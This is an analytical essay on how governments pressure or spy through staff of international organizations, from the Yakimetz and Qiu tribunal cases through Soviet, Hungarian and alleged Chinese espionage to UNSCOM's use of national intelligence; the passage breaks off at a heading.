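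Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States on 9 February. The next day he resigned from the Soviet Foreign Ministry and all his other Soviet posts, and told the Secretary-General that he wanted to continue in his UN job. The UN put him on special leave with full pay from 1 March. It barred him from its buildings on 11 March but promoted him in June.

The ban had an odd effect on security. It kept Yakimetz out of the building when he had just broken with his government and given up the job through which Moscow could put pressure on him, while Soviet colleagues who still answered to the mission went to work as usual. The Secretary-General later explained that he had wanted to avoid disruption because two member states were in dispute over Yakimetz, which was an understandable concern.

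In October Yakimetz asked for an extension or, preferably, a career appointment. The General Assembly had decided in 1982 that staff with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. His chief supported an extension. On 23 November the personnel office, acting on instructions from the Secretary-General's office, told Yakimetz that his contract would end on 26 December. His chief called it "extraordinary" that nobody had consulted him.

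When Yakimetz appealed, the UN replied that his case differed from most because his contract was based on a secondment, and that he could not expect a renewal "without the involvement of all the parties originally concerned". A senior aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that Soviet consent was essential and that "the Soviets refused". On the day the article appeared, a UN spokesman said that Yakimetz was welcome to apply for any post, including his old one. Yakimetz applied five days later and received no acknowledgement.

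The Tribunal ruled against him on 8 June 1984. It held that he had stayed on secondment until his contract ended, because he could not change a three-sided arrangement by himself. He therefore had no right to expect a renewal. It also held that the Secretary-General alone could decide how to give "every reasonable consideration" to a career appointment. It accepted his statement that he had given that consideration, and did not ask when or how. One member dissented.

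The Tribunal also mentioned a "widely held belief" that officials who break their ties with their country can no longer meet the conditions for UN employment. If this had been the law, a government could have ended an official's UN career by driving him to change his nationality.

### The International Court's opinion and the dissents

A UN committee then asked the International Court of Justice to review the judgment. In its opinion of 27 May 1987, the Court held unanimously that the Tribunal had not failed to exercise its jurisdiction, and by 11 votes to 3 that it had made no error of law relating to the Charter (summarized in the UN's legal yearbook, United Nations, 1987).

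The majority upheld the judgment with reservations. They found the Tribunal's treatment of some points unclear, and noted that it could have read the officials' statements as evidence that Soviet refusal had counted for more than the Secretary-General admitted. But they believed their task was to look for errors about the Charter, not to retry the facts. They also weakened the "widely held belief" by tracing it to remarks some delegates made in 1953, which the General Assembly had never adopted. The Italian judge, Roberto Ago, went further in a separate opinion and called the belief incompatible with the idea of an international civil service.

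Yakimetz had also complained that the Soviet Union had pressured the Secretary-General. The Court saw no evidence of this, but added that evidence would have made no difference, because the Tribunal could rule on the organization's conduct but not on a member state's.

The dissenters, Schwebel, Sir Robert Jennings of Britain and Jens Evensen of Norway, thought that the Secretary-General had never considered Yakimetz for a career at all. Schwebel pointed out that the UN's letter gave the secondment as the reason for refusing to pass Yakimetz's name to the appointments board. He asked how the Secretary-General could have been considering a permanent career for a man whose eating in the cafeteria he regarded as potentially disruptive. He also argued that a Secretary-General can breach Article 100 without receiving any instruction. A Secretary-General who acts on the mistaken belief that he needs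 a government's consent gives that government a decision that belongs to him.

The dissenters were more convincing on the facts. Nobody produced a document from 1983 that showed real consideration of a career appointment, and the letters suggest there was none. The majority's answer depends almost entirely on their narrow reading of their own role. The judges' nationalities don't fully explain the result. The Soviet judge was in the majority and all three dissenters came from NATO countries, but Ago, who voted with the majority, was from Italy, which was also in NATO.

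### Three Chinese reporters

Qiu and two colleagues, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, brought the next important case. They were verbatim reporters, who produce the written record of what delegates say. They had trained on a UN language course at an institute in Beijing and joined the UN in 1984 on five-year contracts. Their letters of appointment described them as "on secondment from the Government of China".

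In May 1989 their department asked the personnel office to put Qiu, Yao and four other Chinese reporters on the path to career appointments, and in June it made the same request for Zhou. In August it instead had the UN ask China to extend the three men's secondments by two years. China agreed to extend them only until the end of December and said it would propose successors.

The United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* describes how officials from the Chinese mission repeatedly telephoned a UN personnel director and sought him out in conference rooms because they wanted the rotation of Chinese language staff to continue. Nobody kept a record of these conversations.

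The three men believed they were losing their jobs because they had refused to hand over their salaries. They told the Secretary-General that China had agreed to extend the contracts of the other three reporters who had joined with them. The three men offered their resignations to the Chinese authorities, though Yao wrote that he was not aware of belonging to any Chinese government body.

The UN gave three reasons for refusing them career appointments. Chinese delegates, the main users of the service, needed to trust the people who recorded their words. Staff with openly hostile political views could not work together. Ending rotation might also endanger the Beijing course that supplied the UN's Chinese language staff.

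On 25 May 1990 the Tribunal rejected all of this, starting with the claim that the men were on secondment. The UN could not produce any document describing the jobs from which China had supposedly lent them, or the terms on which they could return. Qiu had earlier taught English and worked for an export company, Yao had taught at an agricultural college, and Zhou had been a student. The Tribunal called secondment "an objective situation", which neither the UN nor a government could create just by using the word. Since the three were not on loan, the Secretary-General should not have asked China for permission to keep them, or followed its answer.

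The Tribunal then examined the UN's reasons. Nobody had ever complained about the men's work or accused them of hostility to colleagues, so the UN was punishing them for things it imagined they might do. The Tribunal called the danger to the Beijing course "pure speculation". Rotation was lawful in principle, but only through proper secondment. Even then, it could not rule out career appointments.

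The Tribunal ordered the UN either to give the men career appointments from February 1990 or to pay them three years' salary each, a year more than its normal maximum. Knox (1991) reports in *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* that they received the appointments. The Tribunal did not rule on their claim about the salary payments to the Chinese mission because they had raised it too late.

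### What a government can still refuse

A government can still refuse to extend a genuine secondment. Yakimetz had a real post at the Soviet Foreign Ministry and had signed a letter describing him as on loan. The three reporters had signed similar letters, but had no government jobs that the UN could identify. A government that wants to keep its power over renewal therefore needs to document the secondment properly.

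Knox notes that the UN usually recorded a secondment only with a note on the letter of appointment. About 500 professional staff were on secondment in 1990, and about 430 of them came from seven countries. If the Tribunal had applied its strict test for secondment to all of them, many might not have counted as seconded.

A government has no veto over a separate career appointment. As Canada argued in its submission to the International Court, quoted by Schwebel, a home state's views may be relevant to whether someone suits the job, but the Secretary-General cannot refuse a person solely because that state has withheld its consent. A seconded official can therefore resign from the government and ask the organization to keep him.

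The official may still fail, because the Secretary-General has wide discretion. The two cases also give a Secretary-General who wants to please a government an unfortunate incentive to say little about his reasons. In Yakimetz's case, the UN told the Tribunal that it had considered everything, gave no details and won. In Qiu's case, it gave its reasons, and the Tribunal rejected all of them.

Even when an official wins before the Tribunal, the home government keeps most of its other means of pressure. Qiu and his colleagues gained secure jobs in New York, but the Tribunal could not protect their prospects or their families in China. These legal rights therefore help only officials who are willing to give up a great deal at home.

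### Why the UN gave up most of its free staff

Gratis personnel depend on their governments even more than seconded officials do, because their governments pay them throughout. The UN nevertheless took on many of them in the early 1990s, because peacekeeping was expanding quickly, headquarters had few military planners, and member states did not want to pay for more posts. Governments, mostly of rich countries, lent officers and specialists at no charge. The United States also lent lawyers and investigators to the new war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

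The lending states argued that secondment was the fastest way to get scarce skills. Armies already employed people who could plan the movement of a brigade, and the UN could have one of them at a desk within weeks. Ordinary recruitment took much longer, and a career post might outlast the mission that required it. Ending secondment would also remove experienced people from ongoing operations.

Developing countries replied that the staff were free only to the UN. Home governments had to cover several years of an officer's salary, so in practice rich states could buy places in the Secretariat that poor states could not afford. Many of the troops in the field came from developing countries, while officers from richer ones did much of the planning in New York. Lending staff in this way also bypassed the normal rules on recruitment and the spread of nationalities. It was also hard to see how officers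 could owe their duties to the UN alone when their governments paid and promoted them.

In September 1997 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to phase out most gratis personnel, and the majority had left by early 1999. A 1999 UN instruction allowed only narrow exceptions.

The developing countries were right about who benefited, and they did not need to prove that any officer had been disloyal. But under their remedy, the UN lost some expertise when the officers left and had to find money for replacements. States that object to free staff have to be willing to pay for those replacements.

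### How loyal staff are in practice

All of this concerns what governments can do to their nationals. It is much harder to find out how often officials give way.

Some Soviet officials on the UN staff served their government openly. In January 1962, during a debate on the Congo, the Soviet Under Secretary-General passed five pencilled notes to the Soviet delegate while other delegations watched. In 1978, about 500 schoolchildren holding a model General Assembly at the UN's offices in Geneva voted to abolish the separate seats of Soviet Ukraine and Byelorussia, and the next morning they found the doors locked. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the Soviet ambassador had complained, and a Soviet official in charge of conference services had shut the children out without asking the director of the building.

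These stories show that some officials served their government openly, but not how common this was, because American agencies picked the stories to make a point. The Soviet staff also included Yakimetz, and even those agencies thought that only about a quarter of the staff were intelligence officers.

Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol (2008) surveyed and interviewed current and former seconded national experts at the European Commission, the EU's executive, for *The Compound Machinery of Government*. They found that the experts were guided mainly by their department in the Commission, their professional expertise and, to some extent, the interests of the EU as a whole. This was so even though their pay and usually their next job come from their home governments. The finding makes sense, because people tend to take on the concerns of the office where they spend their days, and most of the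 work gives a home ministry little reason to interfere.

But the experts were describing themselves. Self-reports cannot detect a spy, because a spy would give the same answers as a loyal colleague. They also cannot reveal a bias that the official has not noticed. Most Commission work is not secret, so the survey provides little evidence about people who handle material that their governments badly want.

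Studies of budget allocations avoid the problem of self-report. Gehring and Schneider (2018), in *Towards the Greater Good?*, compared EU countries' shares of the budget when they did and did not supply the commissioner for agriculture, who controlled a very large fund. Supplying the commissioner raised a country's share of the whole EU budget by about one percentage point, or some €850 million a year. Commissioners swear to be independent, but they are politicians nominated by their governments, and many hope for another job at home. The result therefore suggests a risk with senior people who have discretion over money, but it may not apply to a seconded expert several levels down.

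Kaja and Werker (2010) found something similar at the World Bank. Developing countries received roughly twice as much funding from the Bank's main lending arm while they had a seat on its board. Board members are supposed to speak for countries, so this is not disloyalty, but it does suggest that having a representative present helps. Kaja and Werker thought informal influence explained the effect better than votes did.

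Neither study can show whether a commissioner or director did anything improper. A commissioner from a farming country may simply understand its problems best. Budget figures also wouldn't reveal an official who copied a file but didn't influence any decision.

In the Commission survey, the experts' attachment to the Commission largely faded once they had gone home. This may be the survey's most useful finding for an organization with secrets, because the experts would still remember what they had learned there.

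## How states recruit or place informants inside international organizations

A government can get an informant inside an organization by placing an intelligence officer in a post, approaching one of its nationals who already works there, or accepting a staff member's unsolicited offer to help.

Placing an intelligence officer takes the most preparation. The home state needs a vacancy, a candidate who looks qualified and often an invented career history. This leaves evidence, such as application forms that someone can check or a series of people from one ministry in the same job. Colleagues may also notice that the officer is often away or knows little about the work.

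A national who already works for an international organization has real qualifications and needs no cover story. But to recruit one, the government must find out who works on what and then ask someone to inform. Anyone who refuses can report the request, so the risk of exposure grows with each person the government asks.

An informant who volunteers needs little more than someone to receive the material. There is no forged CV or clumsy recruitment attempt to detect, so the organization may have no sign of the spying except the copying of material. A volunteer may also choose a state other than his own, as the physicist Klaus Fuchs did when he offered atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

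### Soviet officers in the UN Secretariat

In its 1985 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence estimated that about a quarter of the Soviet nationals in the UN Secretariat were officers of the KGB or the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The two services had also co-opted many of the others, and every Soviet employee had to help the KGB when asked.

The report did not explain how the American agencies arrived at a quarter, and it used "Secretariat" sometimes for the UN itself and sometimes for the whole UN system. The number of officers would be about 117 of the 469 Soviet nationals at the UN itself, or about 193 of the 773 across the system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *National News in Brief* (1985) used the larger reading, reporting 200 spies among 800 Soviet employees.

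Other estimates were higher. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's U.N. Outpost* reports that the head of the FBI's New York division said about 30 per cent of Soviet UN employees were KGB officers. Lichenstein put the share for the whole Soviet bloc at 35 to 50 per cent but gave no source. These figures only weakly confirm one another, because the FBI may well have contributed to the Senate estimate. The agencies may have had good evidence from surveillance and defectors that they could not publish, but without it the figure of a quarter is an informed guess by an adversary.

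The exact share of Soviet staff who were intelligence officers probably matters less than the general duty of Soviet staff to help the KGB. A translator who had to answer the KGB's questions could reveal as much as an intelligence officer. Arkady Shevchenko, the senior Soviet official at the UN until he defected in 1978, wrote in his memoir that every Soviet national who took the UN oath "must commit perjury" (*Spying at the U.N.*, New York Times, 1985).

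The Senate report describes how the KGB got its officers into UN posts. The KGB invented a background for its candidate, and the Foreign Ministry entered it on the forms. The UN's information office in Moscow, which the KGB staffed and controlled, then handled the application. If Moscow badly wanted a post, it put forward an outstanding candidate, as it did for director of the UN library in New York. If it had no qualified candidate, it falsified a CV.

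KGB officers inside the UN needed time for intelligence work, so the Soviets usually made one of them the second most senior Soviet official in an office. He could then release the others from their UN duties to do what people at the UN called "other work". This was easy to arrange for the Russian translators, who all worked in one section under Soviet supervisors.

Much of this work targeted the host state rather than the UN. Soviet staff of the Secretariat could travel around the United States without the restrictions that applied to Soviet diplomats, and their UN identification did not show their nationality. In 1973 Anatoliy Andreyev, an intelligence officer with a job in the UN library, went to a librarians' conference on Long Island and got to know a civilian employee of the American armed forces. They exchanged unclassified documents for a year before Andreyev offered the employee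 financial help in return for particular classified ones. He left the country after a quiet American protest. American courts tried a few Soviet UN employees, but departures like his left little public evidence for checking the estimates.

The KGB also wanted access to the UN's personnel office, whose files showed which employees had money troubles, a character weakness or a dispute with a supervisor. An officer placed there could pick out other staff for the KGB to approach.

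### A Russian officer with a Brazilian passport

The Soviet officers at the UN were openly Soviet. Russia could not lend an official to the International Criminal Court in The Hague in the same way, because it is not a member. In March 2022 the Court opened an investigation into alleged crimes in Ukraine, which gave Russia a strong reason to want an informant there.

The following month the Dutch authorities turned back a man who had flown in to begin an internship at the Court, and sent him to Brazil. His papers identified him as Viktor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian. In June the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, announced that he was Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It warned that he could have gathered information at the Court, recruited sources and tried to get into its computer systems. A court in Brazil convicted him of using false documents.

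Cherkasov had spent about a decade building the identity and had used it to earn a master's degree in Washington. This method requires far more work from the home state than a secondment, and a careful check of the birth records might have exposed him. But an organization that receives a genuine degree and a Brazilian passport has little reason to suspect that the applicant is Russian. The Court's recruitment process let him through before counterintelligence officers stopped him.

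### The Hungarian network in Brussels

Hungary's foreign intelligence service, the Information Office, relied mainly on nationals already in post. *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán's Secret Brussels Spy Network* (Panyi, 2025) reconstructs the operation from interviews with more than a dozen mostly anonymous insiders, including people familiar with the service and EU officials it had tried to recruit. Panyi worked for the Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36, with Belgian and German partners.

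According to Panyi, the operation took place between 2012 and 2018, while Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government was in growing conflict with the European Commission over media freedom, the courts and the misuse of EU money. The government wanted early warning of measures against it. One source said the service profiled every Hungarian at the Commission who might have intelligence value. It searched state databases and public sources, commissioned background studies, and then chose whom to approach.

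The approaches came from officers who worked under diplomatic cover at Hungary's Permanent Representation, its embassy to the EU. In 2013 and 2014 one of them, whom Panyi calls E., invited Hungarian officials to coffee and wanted introductions to other Hungarians. One official wondered whether a job offer was coming. He eventually told E. whom he knew at the Commission and the European Parliament, though the information was trivial.

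Another official handled a subject on which Budapest and the Commission disagreed. E. told him that the foreign ministry wanted to consult him in Budapest. Shortly before the meeting, a caller moved it from the ministry to a café in a shopping mall. Only one person came, D., whose business card gave no job title. D. asked him for internal Commission documents and said, "We're both Hungarians, working for the same goal." The official refused and left.

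The head of the network, V., was more patient at first. From 2015 to 2017 he met a Commission official a few times a year, usually in a park, and asked about EU business and gossip. Then he asked the official to sign a recruitment paper. He knew that personal payment would not tempt the official, so he offered to find funding for an organization the official cared about. The official declined to sign but was willing to keep meeting him. According to Hubenko (2025), in *Hungary found to have sent agents to spy on EU*, the signature mattered because the Hungarian service classed people who agreed verbally as "trusted domestic contacts" and those who signed as "secret collaborators".

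Some officers wanted to change the Commission's work as well as learn about it. Hungarian staff who dealt with economic and financial matters complained that officers told them what to put into draft reports and what to take out. Complying would have breached their duty of independence.

The network also used a placed officer, E., who became a seconded national expert in a counterintelligence unit of one of the EU's security departments after leaving the Permanent Representation. The official who had refused D. came across E.'s name in a staff directory. He and the colleague whom E. had taken for coffee wrote to the Commission's security department. A member of the department thanked them but did not consider the matter serious, because E. had not worked on anything relevant to Hungary and the secondment was to end within days. The two officials thought E. had been able to see the entire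 personnel database. If so, E. had the kind of access the KGB had wanted at the UN.

Haste ruined the operation. Budapest gave the officers a day to answer its requests, and they began contacting people by ordinary text message. V. tried to recruit so openly that some EU staff reported him. His exposure in 2017 compromised nearly everyone in the network, according to Panyi's sources.

### What the Commission confirmed in 2026

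The Commission opened an investigation on 9 October 2025, the day the first press reports appeared. Piotr Serafin, the commissioner for administration and fighting fraud, led it. Telex's *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* describes the findings, which are set out in an April 2026 document that Politico obtained.

The investigators confirmed the main claims. Hungary had sent several intelligence officers to its mission between 2013 and 2016. The officers approached Hungarian staff at the Commission and tried to collect detailed information about work that interested their government. They were discreet at first but much more open from 2015. Hungarian officials in Brussels learned about them, which seems to have made them less effective. The Commission believed the activity ended in 2016, a year before V.'s last reported meetings with the official who refused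 to sign.

Zsiros reported in *EU clears Hungary's Várhelyi in Brussels spying probe* that a Commission spokesman said there was no evidence that any staff had been recruited. Panyi's sources, however, described secret collaborators who were exposed along with V. They may not have been Commission staff, because the service had also recruited Hungarian ministry officials posted to the Permanent Representation. But an investigation in Brussels could easily miss a recruit whose signed paper was on file in Budapest.

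The Commission could not attribute responsibility to anyone but the officers, and blamed its "limited tools". It can question its own employees, but it cannot search a member state's mission or make that state open its intelligence files. The officers also had diplomatic immunity.

This limit mattered most for Olivér Várhelyi, Hungary's ambassador to the EU from 2015 to 2019 and by then the commissioner for health and animal welfare. Panyi found no sign that he had taken part in covert operations, but thought he almost certainly knew about them, since he was formally the officers' superior and had lectured to the service's leaders on EU affairs. Várhelyi told the Commission's president that he had known nothing. Péter Magyar, who worked at the same mission until 2015, said Várhelyi "did not reveal the whole truth".

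The Commission closed the case the day before Magyar was due to replace Orbán as prime minister, and Várhelyi kept his post. Press reports described him as cleared, which is accurate about the outcome, but the investigators lacked the means to assign responsibility, so they did not show that he had none. The leak of the findings in July brought new calls for him to resign, according to Euronews' *Leaked EU document confirms Hungarian spy ring, renews pressure on Commissioner Várhelyi* (2026).

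### The arrest of a NATO intern

On 23 July 2026 Belgian police searched the home and workplace of a Canadian intern at SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters near Mons. The authorities detained her the next day. Prosecutors said they suspected her of spying for a third country and belonging to a criminal organization (ABC News, *Intern arrested in Belgium on suspicion of spying inside NATO military headquarters*, 2026). No court has reached a verdict on these allegations.

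The prosecutors did not name the country, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that it was China, according to AsiaOne's *Arrested Canadian Nato intern suspected of spying for China, sources say* (2026). A security source said the intern had worked in SHAPE's IT department for about a year. Her online CV listed earlier work at the European Space Agency and the World Trade Organization.

NATO leaves security checks on interns to their home countries. *What we know about the Canadian intern accused of spying on NATO* (Trinh and Hanes, 2026) reports that Canada's intelligence service had vetted the intern before she started. After her arrest, the Canadian government said it would review its screening. SHAPE's security staff raised the alarm after observing her behaviour. In April someone had found her near the office of NATO's top commander in Europe, according to La Lettre's *The incident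 that alerted NATO to China's alleged espionage* (2026). The same report says Belgian security services now suspect accomplices inside and outside the alliance.

SHAPE said it had no indication that the affair had affected its operations. On 31 August, prosecutors announced that an appeals court had upheld the intern's detention for another month, according to The Brussels Times' *SHAPE intern suspected of spying remains in custody* (2026).

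If the allegation is true, it is unclear whether a foreign service sent her, approached her after she arrived, or accepted her offer of help. In each case, she would have been serving a state other than the one that vetted her.

### Nationality and suspicion

Hungary's intelligence service had practical reasons to concentrate on Hungarians. It could look them up in state databases, appeal to their patriotism, offer help with a career at home and meet them in Budapest without attracting attention. Even the EU's security procedures helped, because staff who need access to classified documents must first pass a check by their own country. A hostile home government therefore learns which of its nationals handle the most sensitive work.

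Nationality was therefore a good guide to whom the service would approach, but a much poorer one to who would agree. The officials who described direct requests for documents or a signature all said they had refused. They are a biased sample, since a recruit would be unlikely to talk to a journalist, but the Commission did not find a recruit either.

Suspicion nevertheless falls on everyone of the same nationality. A large media company in a dispute with the Orbán government had asked the Commission for help. It believed that details of a closed meeting had reached Budapest and suspected a Hungarian on the Commission's negotiating team, though Panyi reports no proof against that person. Another Hungarian official, who had worked on a report critical of the government, said Várhelyi had complained to a superior that the official was hostile to the government. Hungarians loyal to the Commission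 could therefore be distrusted by outsiders because of their nationality and also get into trouble with Budapest for doing their jobs properly.

In the 1980s, the United States restricted UN staff by nationality. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations* describes a law that extended the travel limits on Soviet-bloc diplomats to Secretariat officials from the same countries. American agencies estimated that about a quarter of the Soviet officials were intelligence officers. The measure was defensible even for the others, because they had to help the KGB on request and Moscow could punish them if they refused. The case for treating Hungarian career officials this way would be far weaker, because Budapest did not choose them for their jobs and several turned away its intelligence officers.

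Rules based on nationality can also miss the spy. Under such a rule, the International Criminal Court would have treated Cherkasov as a Brazilian. The NATO intern was a citizen of a member state, and Belgian prosecutors called her a Canadian "of Chinese origin" in their first announcement. If an organization responded by watching everyone with Chinese ancestry, it would be judging people by their families and discouraging the staff most likely to recognize an approach from China.

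The Brussels case shows how much an organization can lose if staff are discouraged from reporting approaches. Hungarian officials noticed that E. and G., both officers under diplomatic cover, knew too little about their supposed subjects or asked about matters outside their jobs. One official warned colleagues to stay away from G., and two reported E. in writing. Staff who report an approach also reveal that a foreign service is interested in them. They are less likely to report if they expect to lose their access, or if they have seen the security department dismiss a colleague's warning.

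## UNSCOM: inspectors who depended on national intelligence services

The UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, had people from intelligence services on its teams because its chairman had asked governments for them, whereas Hungary's officers in Brussels worked without the European Commission's agreement. The UN Security Council set up UNSCOM in April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme. Economic sanctions would stay in force until Iraq had disarmed. UNSCOM answered to the Council, and the Secretary-General had no control over its operations.

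### Why UNSCOM borrowed its experts and equipment

Iraq was supposed to declare its weapons so that inspectors could check the list and destroy them, but it hid much of what it had. In 1991 David Kay, an American who led early nuclear inspections, arrived unannounced at a military base, and his team saw trucks slipping out of the back gate. The inspectors chased them and photographed equipment for enriching uranium. Kay told Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), an American television documentary, that he doubted he would ever have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) made the same point while the search was still going on.

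UNSCOM kept only a small group of experienced people in New York. For each inspection it put together a new team of linguists, biologists, computer specialists, rocket engineers and soldiers, many of them on loan from governments, much like gratis personnel. More than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999).

Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined UNSCOM in September 1991 to help build what it called an Information Assessment Unit, so TIME magazine's report that UNSCOM never had an intelligence section of its own is slightly unfair. But the unit could only file and compare photographs that others had taken. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane with its crew and supplied satellite pictures. The UN employed nobody who could read U-2 photographs, so UNSCOM also had to borrow interpreters, and nearly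 everyone with that skill worked for an intelligence service.

Other governments contributed too. UNSCOM's second chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, counted 40 or more, and Russia's contribution included a senior KGB officer who had once served in New York. According to the journalists Vest and Madsen (1999), France and Russia also used inspectors as spies for their own ends.

UNSCOM's main protection was its inspectors' promise of secrecy. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, said that they had to sign a contract never to reveal what they found to their governments or the public. Ritter insisted that people on loan took orders only from Ekéus. Kay was less confident and called the arrangement "a bargain with the devil". He expected intelligence agencies to use their access to Iraq more and more for their own missions, often for legitimate reasons.

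Ritter tried to reduce UNSCOM's dependence on the United States by finding a second source of intelligence. He thought the CIA's analysis of the U-2 photographs was inadequate, and from July 1995 he took the film to Israel, with permission from Ekéus and the US government. In an interview for Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, he said that without Israeli help UNSCOM would have run out of useful information by the end of that year. Israel benefited by seeing the American pictures. The arrangement made UNSCOM somewhat less dependent on Washington but involved it in a secret relationship with one of Iraq's enemies.

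### Listening to Saddam Hussein's guards

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Iraqi president Saddam Hussein, defected to Jordan and revealed how much UNSCOM had missed. He also explained that the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard moved weapons and documents to hide them from the inspectors. The same units protected Saddam, so anyone who listened to their radios to find weapons would also learn about his security.

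Ritter had proposed that year that Israel provide scanners and recorders for inspectors to carry. Ekéus approved the plan in 1996. The operation began in February, according to *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) in the Boston Globe. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) in the Washington Post gives the fullest account of how it worked. Inspectors mapped the frequencies that the security units used, recorded their coded conversations, and delivered the tapes by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

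The recordings included orders to hide material and warnings that inspectors were on their way. By the time analysts had decoded and translated them, it was too late to act, but they helped UNSCOM understand how Iraq concealed things. Lynch's sources said inspectors could listen in from their Baghdad headquarters. That may be compatible with the Post's account, since a team can record a coded conversation live and understand it only weeks later.

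TIME reported that the scanners came from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, while Lynch reported that they came from the United States. Both countries may have provided some of them.

No one seriously disputes that Ekéus approved this stage. He also said that in early 1997 he told members of the Security Council that the search for weapons might produce information useful for tracking Saddam. If so, those members were warned, but the published accounts give only his word for it. Ritter said that when his team came across anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". But UNSCOM could dump only its own copy, and the foreign analysts who decoded the tapes had already heard them.

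### The United States takes over

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. American officials said that Ekéus and Butler had feared for inspectors' lives if the Iraqis found the portable equipment. TIME added that the British were tired of going through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of it useless. Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could have the results to itself. All three accounts could be true, because the danger was real and a government that wanted full control could have cited it.

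The new system worked without inspectors. Automated devices hidden in ordinary-looking objects picked out frequencies of interest to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American communications interception service, and sent the signals by satellite to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. TIME reported that officers of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had entered Baghdad as UNSCOM personnel to install the devices. Vest and Madsen noted that the press accounts hardly agreed on such details, and that the New York Times had described a single CIA spy.

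Within UNSCOM, the US government allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. The Israelis had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, but the NSA gave it partial ones. Some UNSCOM officials thought the NSA was deliberately working slowly to hide how good the system was.

Ritter lost his access. American officials were uneasy about his marriage to a Russian and about an investigation into whether he had given classified information to Israel. He called the investigation absurd, because his superiors and the US government had approved his contacts there. When he resigned in August 1998, he complained that the United States had not given UNSCOM a single briefing from the new system. US officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM. They may have been right, since Ritter would no longer have known what Butler received. But other UNSCOM officials were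 also suspicious, so the Americans arranged for them to look at the raw material at Fort Meade. As Lippman and Gellman pointed out, UNSCOM could not check whether it was getting everything relevant to its work.

Butler said it was "completely false" that he had handed an UNSCOM function to the Americans. The evidence about who had control is against him. The United States owned the devices, decoded the signals and chose what to pass on, and its officials described this as taking over. There is no good evidence, though, that Butler meant to help anyone overthrow Saddam.

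### What the United States gained beyond inspection

The first detailed reports appeared in the Post and the Globe on 6 January 1999. The next day American officials, who had until then denied using the intelligence for their own purposes, confirmed to the Post that they had kept some of the material, including some that might help to destabilize the Iraqi government. They described it as a bonus from work that UNSCOM had requested, and said it had been of little value. A senior intelligence official told TIME that it "helped us only moderately". Their account is plausible because the United States already had many other ways of watching Iraq, though the officials had reason to play down the gain.

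The more serious charge concerns Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq from 16 to 19 December 1998. Ritter noticed that the bombs had hit the exact parts of a barracks in Tikrit where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept. He said only his inspection team could have known where they slept. Butler strongly doubted this, and thought the Pentagon would not rely on one source for something so serious.

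William Arkin, a defence analyst who had been in touch with almost a dozen officers and analysts familiar with the planning, supported part of Ritter's claim. He wrote in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) that the folders UNSCOM had prepared for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders pilots used to bomb them. Of the 100 targets, 49 were part of Saddam's government and security apparatus, and only 13 were weapons facilities.

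Ritter's and Arkin's accounts together make it likely that UNSCOM's work helped to choose targets. The role of the radio intercepts is less clear, although US officials conceded to TIME that the devices had picked up details about possible targets. Arkin's evidence was about inspection files. Even without listening devices, an inspector who has walked through a barracks can remember its layout, and his home state can ask him about it later.

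### Antennas hidden in the camera system

UNSCOM's chairmen had approved eavesdropping on Saddam's guards, but they denied knowing about a separate American operation that used the cameras UNSCOM had placed at Iraqi factories and laboratories.

At first these cameras recorded onto tapes, and staff had to drive out to collect the tapes and change the batteries. The United States offered to build a radio relay that would send the pictures straight to Baghdad, and American technicians installed it in 1996. On 2 March 1999 the Post reported that the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, explained that this operation differed from the earlier one because UNSCOM had not known about it and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons.

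The Post's report is well supported, because it draws on US government employees and documents, but the US government did not confirm it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told of the operation. Ekéus, Butler and the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all said they had not known. Ekéus called the operation "a fatal lack of judgment", while Butler said only that it would have been wrong if it had happened.

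By his own account, Ritter once noticed activity in Iraq, under UNSCOM's cover, that he suspected was American spying without Ekéus's approval. He took his concerns to Duelfer, who told him to "stop digging" because he was getting into matters of national security and might end up in trouble with the FBI. Ritter gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memorandum and did not tell Ekéus. "But I'm American, above all else," he explained, and wondered whether he had been a coward.

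Ritter is the only source for this account. He admitted that he might have misread what he saw, and he refused to say whether it involved the cameras. If the account is accurate, it is the affair's clearest example of divided loyalty. Ritter had quarrelled with the CIA for years on UNSCOM's behalf, yet he kept silent towards his own chairman without needing to be ordered to. He did so because he did not want to expose an American operation, and because he could have been punished under American law if he had.

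Another of Ritter's accounts has weaker support. In June 1996, nine CIA covert operatives were on a team inspecting Special Republican Guard sites while the United States was backing a coup by officers from that force. Ritter suspected a connection, and an Iraqi official told him the inspection was being used to help the plot. But Ritter said he had "no direct evidence" of a connection.

### Why UNSCOM ended

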